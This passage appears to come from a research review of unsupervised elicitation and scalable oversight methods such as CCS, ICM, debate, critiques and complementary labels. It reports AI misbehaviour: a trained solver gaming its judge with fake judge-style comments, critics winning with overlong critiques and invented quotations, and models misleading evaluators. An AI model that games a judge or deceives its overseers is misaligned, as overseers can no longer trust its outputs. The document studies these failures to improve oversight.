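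Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the added questions may have confused it simply by being unusual, which weakens the result as evidence of hidden knowledge.

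### Any yes-or-no property satisfies the loss

CCS depends on the claim that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. For example, the "Yes" statement could score 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, with the "No" statement getting the opposite score. For "Are cats reptiles?", the scores are 1 and 0, so the loss is (1 + 0 − 1)² + 0² = 0, even though the answer "Yes" is wrong.

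The proof shows that such scores exist, but not that training a probe will find them. In experiments it often did. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. (They may only have detected whether the last word matched the one in Alice's opinion.)

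In a third test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the answers Alice would have given about companies.

The consistency loss may contribute little to the accuracy of CCS. Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't use consistency. It finds the direction along which the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations varies most across questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy with PCA, about a point less than with CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods tend to give the same answers.

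Burns argued in 2022 that only a few features would resemble truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different parties, cultures and famous people believe. Extra consistency rules wouldn't necessarily exclude these, since a person's beliefs can be consistent too. In the diamond example, a careful person who believes the diamond is in the room will also deny that it is gone, so the human-imitator and the truth-reporter both have a loss of zero.

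*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes two things researchers may want from a probe's direction. The first is that the direction separates true statements from false ones. The second is that moving a statement's activations along it makes the model treat the statement as having the opposite truth value.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, adds a second requirement. The labels must be free of contradictions, and the model must also be able to predict each label from all the others. ICM looks for the set of labels with the highest value of

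score = α × Σ log P(label | example, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The paper illustrates this with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

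Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can claims 3 and 4. The table uses invented probabilities to compare three sets of labels that contain no contradictions.

| Claims labelled "true" | Probability of each label, given the other three | Sum of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.9 | −0.42 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | −1.43 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | −3.67 |

The third set follows no single rule, so its labels are hard to predict. The second follows the rule "true means more harmful", but this conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". So if the model understands the concept, ICM can often determine which side is true and which is false, but CCS can't.

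Trying every combination of labels would take far too long. The program starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search continues.

The researchers then trained Llama models on the resulting labels or put the labels in the prompt as examples. The table shows the percentage of test cases each method got right.

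| Task | CCS | ICM | Labels supplied with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The supplied labels are gold labels except in the third row, where each is one crowd worker's opinion.

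The last task comes closest to one that humans can't judge, though the bloggers' genders are on record. The model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. Five hired readers identified the man's post only 60% of the time. ICM did about as well as gold labels and far better than the readers. But people's mistakes on this task are not much different from guesses, so the result doesn't show what ICM would do where people confidently share a wrong belief and have written it into the model's training text.

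Anthropic also tried a version of ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet. An assistant trained with a reward model based on ICM labels matched, on average, one trained on production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code, with another Anthropic reward model as the judge.

ICM fails completely if nothing leads the model to the intended concept. The researchers invented a preference for poems that contain the word "sun" but asked only which poem was better. ICM's labels were no more accurate than random guesses.

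### Coherent labels and true labels

Coherence makes labels more useful as examples, even when their accuracy stays the same. When the ICM researchers randomly altered labels while keeping the share of correct ones the same, the altered labels worked less well as examples. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same when they used ICM to predict the opinions of particular groups. On survey questions from different countries, the model reached 71.7% accuracy with ICM labels and 71.2% with gold labels. With less coherent labels that were as accurate as ICM's, it scored about eight points lower, no better than with no examples.

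ICM can recover what Democrats or Republicans think as readily as what is true. This is useful for predicting opinions, but if a model learns better from labels because they fit together, it may also learn coherent mistakes more readily than random ones. ICM improved predictions less for some groups, such as Nigerians and Russians, and made them worse for Brazilians. When a group was poorly represented in the model's training text, Mahbub and colleagues got better results by asking people the questions the model was least certain about.

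Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, trace the missing supervision to the model's original training. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. These probabilities come from that training. In their example, people choose sauces for burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%, and every other combination has at most 17.5%, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, even though mustard, at 35%, is more popular on burgers.

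They prove that this kind of method has the best worst-case guarantee when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces the right answers. This explains why a pretrained model is a good starting point. It also means that if the training text makes a false set of answers more probable than the true one, searching harder for coherence will find the false set.

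Too much searching can also lower accuracy in practice. In one of their tests, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems based on its other answers. Accuracy began at 24.9% and was 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers.

### Bootstrapped prompting does about as well

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of ICM matter. Their main alternative, bootstrapped prompting, is much simpler. The model labels some examples without help, those labelled examples go into the prompt for the next batch, and the process repeats once or twice. With a step that removes contradictions, this method closed 83 to 100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many gold-labelled ones. When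 they also trained the model on the labels, the method closed 91 to 99% of the gap to training on gold labels.

Even prompts with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap, so on these tasks the examples mostly show the model what the question is and how to answer it. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised accuracy with gold labels by roughly ten points, while the unsupervised methods gained less, gained nothing or fell to near chance.

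Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original ICM results:

- On the misconceptions task, the rule against contradictions used the gold labels. Answers to the same question had to get the same label if their gold labels matched. One question has four wrong answers, each naming a different city, and a program that recognises one as wrong gets the other three for free.
- On the blog posts, the model was right about 75% of the time with no examples and 78% with gold ones, so there was little left for any method to add.
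- When they ran the published ICM code on the chatbot answers, accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 examples.

One of the original researchers had replicated the results with separate code, so the failure may come from details of the set-up. ICM also takes a lot of compute, because each new label requires checking all the earlier ones.

### The 2026 stress tests

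These tasks all have three features that help unsupervised methods: truth is the most prominent difference between the examples, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. Canavan and colleagues removed these features one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

They gave each method a Llama 3.1 model trained only to predict text, along with unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of an easy one, or both. They tested CCS, PCA, bootstrapped prompting (in place of ICM, which is expensive to run) and an easy-to-hard method. The easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used gold labels on the hard task only to score the methods, set their ceilings and make a few choices, such as which layer of the model to probe.

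The first challenge added a prominent feature other than truth. The model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem after reading that "a professor said the answer is" a certain number, which was correct half the time. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding odd punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two, presumably because these features are less prominent to the model.

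For statements from the fact-checking website, the prompt explicitly asked whether each one was factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning, which was unrelated to correctness in the data. The easy-to-hard probe made the same mistake, although all its training labels were right. On a set of online comments, most methods meant to find sexually explicit comments tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

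The second challenge was unbalanced data, since someone looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. The easy-to-hard probe avoids the imbalance because it never uses this data. Its AUC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Unbalanced data didn't always hurt the unsupervised methods. On maths solutions, CCS and PCA did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, but clearly worse when all were right.

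For the third challenge, they mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no right answer. A good method should give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the political claims scores in between. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

where the two kinds of claim count equally. It is close to 100% if the political scores all sit in the middle of the maths scores, and 50% if both sets have the same average and spread. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUC above 0.8 on the maths. If the averages are equal, a figure of 60% means that the variance of the political scores is two-thirds that of the maths scores.

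*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, reports that some methods had only learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

They hoped to do better in two ways. The first was to combine the approaches, for example by training a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels. The unlabelled examples would point to features that matter in the hard task, and the easy labels would rule out those unrelated to truth. The second was to combine 128 or 256 different probes, weighting each by its agreement with the rest or its performance on the easy task.

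Both helped sometimes. Only combinations of PCA probes followed factual correctness more than political leaning, but they failed on the online comments, where only bootstrapped prompting avoided the mistake. Nobody could have known in advance which method to use for each dataset.

The study didn't cover weak-to-strong training or methods that retrain the whole model, and the models answered without reasoning first. Newer models might do better. Mixing school maths with political opinions is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge.

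### Silent failure

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed when it matters. Suppose half of 1,000 statements are true and half are left-wing, with no connection between the two. A probe that sorts them perfectly by truth and one that sorts them perfectly by political leaning both have a CCS loss of zero. Someone with gold labels can see that the first is 100% accurate and the second 50%, but without those labels the two sets of answers look equally consistent and confident.

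Their example of a real use is detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A company could test its detector on school maths, get excellent results, and then deploy it on cases where it picks up something else, such as how confident the AI system sounds. Nobody could measure the detector's error rate on those cases, so the company might discover the problem only after a disaster.

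### Why some researchers want to continue

Human labels can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Burns, Ye and colleagues argue that a model rewarded for approval may learn to mislead its evaluators, and a method that doesn't use the evaluators' judgments avoids this. Such a method could also improve as models learn more. On the misconceptions task, ICM fell somewhat short of gold labels with an 8-billion-parameter model but roughly matched them with a 70-billion-parameter one, although the leaked labels make this comparison less reliable.

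Coherence may also expose some kinds of deception. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of related maths problems, and then wrong but convincing ones. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much the solutions in each group helped to predict one another. Separately invented errors probably don't fit together well, though errors that follow from one false belief running through all the solutions might.

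Canavan and colleagues next want to build harder tests from tasks that have gold labels but contain the traps expected in real use. In a reply to a reader, a member of the Shrivastava team writes that a method that solved 90% of the problem on such tests, including tests built by other people, would be worth using where a 90% solution helps. Like planting bugs, this approach relies on researchers thinking of traps similar to the ones they miss.

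People also have a role in the proposed use of ICM. They write the principles that an AI system should follow, and the model labels which answers follow them. People then check that the model has understood the principles as intended, with help from other AI systems if necessary.

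## Labels from people helped by AI

People who can't judge a task alone may be able to judge it with help from an AI. A reviewer reading a million lines of code would almost certainly miss a single dangerous instruction. But if a model points to the line and supplies an input that makes the program delete its own backups, the reviewer can run the program on that input in isolation and check whether it does. If this worked on every example, people could label a random sample of the target distribution and use it as the trusted subset.

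A model can help a person judge an answer by criticising it, by debating it with another model, or by splitting the question into parts small enough to check. The person still makes the final decision, but the model's help may be wrong.

### Sandwiching

To test whether AI help improves people's judgments, researchers need a task on which they can tell good judgments from bad ones. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a set-up called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the non-experts but less than the experts. The non-experts answer questions with the model's help, and researchers score their answers against the experts' answers.

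In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can beat both the person and the model, but only while people can correctly answer some questions the model gets wrong.

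Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so replacing its answers with the participants' would have made the labels worse. Reading the model's arguments for both options made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

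Sandwiching only works on tasks that already have gold labels. Good results would justify using the same help on tasks experts can't judge only if it works equally well there, and sandwiching can't test that. If a helped non-expert notices something all the experts missed, it counts as a mistake.

### Critiques

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in an answer, and a person then checks each flaw it reports. Checking a reported flaw should be easier than finding it. For example, it should be easier to confirm that a particular line of code deletes the backups than to find that line.

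If a person confirms a flaw that the AI critic reports, the "bad" label is reliable. A "good" label is harder to justify because the critic may have missed a flaw. Both labels count as gold only if the critic finds every serious flaw and the person rejects any false ones.

According to the review in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), early studies found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but also described flaws that did not exist. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise.

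Elasky and colleagues tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers, using weaker AI models as judges. They compared a judge that read only the solver's defence of its answer with one that also read a critique. In three of five model pairings, the critique raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that counts right and wrong answers equally. The judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers, and further rounds of argument did not improve their scores.

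The critique didn't help in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer less often once it had a critique to read. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a general rule. They propose checking whether a critic is better than the judge before using it, but this also requires gold labels.

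People have the same trouble with help that is too persuasive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested nine kinds of help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web. People used the help to check sentences written by an AI system. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had little confidence. It was right about 60% of them, and people without help were right 69% of the time.

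Showing people the search results and selected quotations, without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that clearly raised average accuracy, to 73%. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right, and didn't lower it when the fact-checker was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made people less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong. Showing two opposing cases side by side, a short form of debate, didn't help.

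The best combination used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of people shown the quotations. It was right on 91.3% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But as people gained practice, the quotations stopped helping, and help that included the AI's verdict and confidence then made people less accurate. The reference answers came from more careful human raters, so the experiment covers only sentences that people can check.

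### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person decides which is right. Each model gains by exposing the other's false claims. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so the honest model would tend to win even if the judge could not have found the answer alone.

The verdict can serve as a gold label only if the honest side can find the flaw in any false argument and explain it in terms the judge can check, and the judge decides on that basis rather than on which side sounds better.

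Early results on debate were mixed. Short debates about a long text didn't help judges in 2022. Debate worked better in later experiments when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, so part of the gain may have come from debaters quoting useful passages. When the judge had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Two newer experiments used human judges who began with their own opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and the debaters could cite reference sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and participants were chosen so that about half started with a false belief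 about the topic. Both experiments compared debate with a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| Experiment | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
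| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Debate helped in both experiments, but the single adviser didn't. The rise from 41.3% overstates the gain, because coin flips would have taken that group to 50%. All of these verdicts are far less accurate than gold labels. About a third were wrong even after the weighted vote. Among the judgments people were most confident in, a little over a quarter of the total, 25% were still wrong.

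Carro and colleagues tested debate with AI models as judges and found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered a small Gemma model's accuracy from 72% to about 48%.

Style can also affect who wins a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Techniques such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

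A judge who does well in a single experiment may do worse once models train against their verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind, with a weaker AI model as the judge. One model wrote solutions to competition-style maths problems, and its reward was the judge's approval. Without a critic, it learned to add comments made to look like the judge's own. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse.

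The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic was trained at the same time. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and held, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

In early runs, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. They think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the damage.

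The critic won almost every debate, which people could notice without gold labels. The problem would have been much harder to spot if the critic had won only the debates it should have lost.

### Splitting the question into parts

A model can also divide a question into smaller ones, give people the parts they can judge, and combine their answers. The final label is gold only if the parts cover the whole question, people answer every part correctly, and the model combines the answers correctly. If a question has nine parts and each answer independently has a 95% chance of being right, all nine are right only 63% of the time.

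In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had people help GPT-5-mini with questions on which it had low confidence. The model split each question into about nine parts and answered them. People then answered the parts on which its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the answers.

On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, accuracy was 25 points higher than when people answered the whole question unaided. It was also 10 points higher on questions that required a web search, but 41.7 points lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Each figure is rough because there were only 122 questions across eight datasets.

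The gain on QuALITY also has little to do with human judgment, because the model passed only 0.5% of the parts of those questions to people and answered the rest itself. On web searches, people answered nearly half of the parts.

Splitting the question didn't help at all on three tests of spotting deception. Given a conversation in which an AI system might have been hiding something while it gave gardening advice, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the system was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered them all correctly and still missed the deception. Similarly, checking a program one file at a time would hide a flaw in how the files interact.

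### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate, too, is meant to handle questions that are too large for the judge by splitting them. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, the opponent disputes one of them, and they repeat this until a person can check the remaining claim. If every claim splits into ten, six rounds narrow a dispute over a million lines of code to a single line. But the opponent has to pick a false claim each time, and it may be unable to find one.

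*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes this as the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits this into ten claims, each that there is no factor in a different tenth of the range from 2 to the number's square root. Nine of the claims are true. The opponent can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, so one claim must be false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factor. If the opponent picks a claim at random, it has a 90% chance of disputing a true one and losing.

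The dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either, so questioning it won't reveal the answer. In this example the judge could run the fast test too, but most questions have no such test. The judge also can't accept that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say that about any long argument, including a correct one.

An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, lets an honest debater with modest computing power withstand a dishonest one with far more. Prover-estimator debate is meant for cases where the opponent can't solve the smaller problems. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, such as 90% for each of the ten, instead of having to name the false one. The other debater, the prover, must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong, which it can't do if it has no idea which claim is false. Ten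 claims at 90% each are weak support for a conclusion that needs all of them.

If the prover tries the same trick again in the next round, the estimator's probability for a claim is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims. For ten claims, that is at most 0.01 each and 0.1 in total, so the verdict is safe only if errors of that size can't change it. This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and the human judge still has to decide the last small claim correctly.

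### Ruling out one answer

Sometimes a person can't find the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. A label that names a wrong option is called a complementary label. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy with such labels.

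Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the researchers choose a specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in the specialist's field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one answer. Because the choice is random, the answer ruled out is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

When the model is wrong, it has therefore picked the excluded option one time in K − 1. When it is right, it never has. If r is the share of these questions on which the model picks the excluded option, then

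accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × r

With four options and a rate of 10%, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%.

An exclusion carries less information than a right answer, so this takes more labels. To reach the same precision, researchers need

1 + (K − 2) / accuracy

exclusions for every ordinary label. That is about four for a model that gets 70% of four-option questions right, and 71 for one that gets 20% right with 16 options.

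Yin and colleagues tested the formula on questions with known answers. On medical exam questions, 300 exclusions gave an average estimate of 92.7% over three runs, the same figure as the full set of correct answers gave. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average was 77.0%, compared with 78.0% from the full set, but the three estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. The formula did worst when the model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The estimate there was 10.8% with exclusions and 19.4% with ordinary labels. Combining the two kinds of label usually gave steadier results than either alone.

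The researchers also used exclusions to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science, maths and medical questions. This is a form of training without right answers, although the researchers used the exclusions only to score whole systems, not to correct individual answers.

No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the exclusions from the known answers, so every exclusion was correct and evenly drawn. They mention expert bias and uncertainty as practical problems but didn't test their effects.

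This kind of bias could do a lot of damage. Suppose each question has one right answer, one tempting wrong answer and two obviously wrong ones. The model picks the right answer 70% of the time and the tempting one 30% of the time. The table shows what happens if specialists tend to exclude only the obviously wrong answers.

| How often the excluded option is the tempting one | Rate at which the model picks it | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
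|---|---|---|---|
| One time in three | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| One time in ten | 3% | 91% | 70% |
| Never | 0% | 100% | 70% |

Choosing the specialists at random prevents this bias if they all answer and are all correct. But the specialist whose field contains the tempting answer may say "I'm not sure", and if the researchers then drop the question, the remaining exclusions are no longer spread evenly across the wrong answers.

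It's worse if that specialist makes the same mistake as the model and says "yes". The tempting answer then becomes an ordinary label, and the model's error counts as correct. Someone has to know the right answers to at least some of the questions to find out which wrong answers the specialists fail to rule out.
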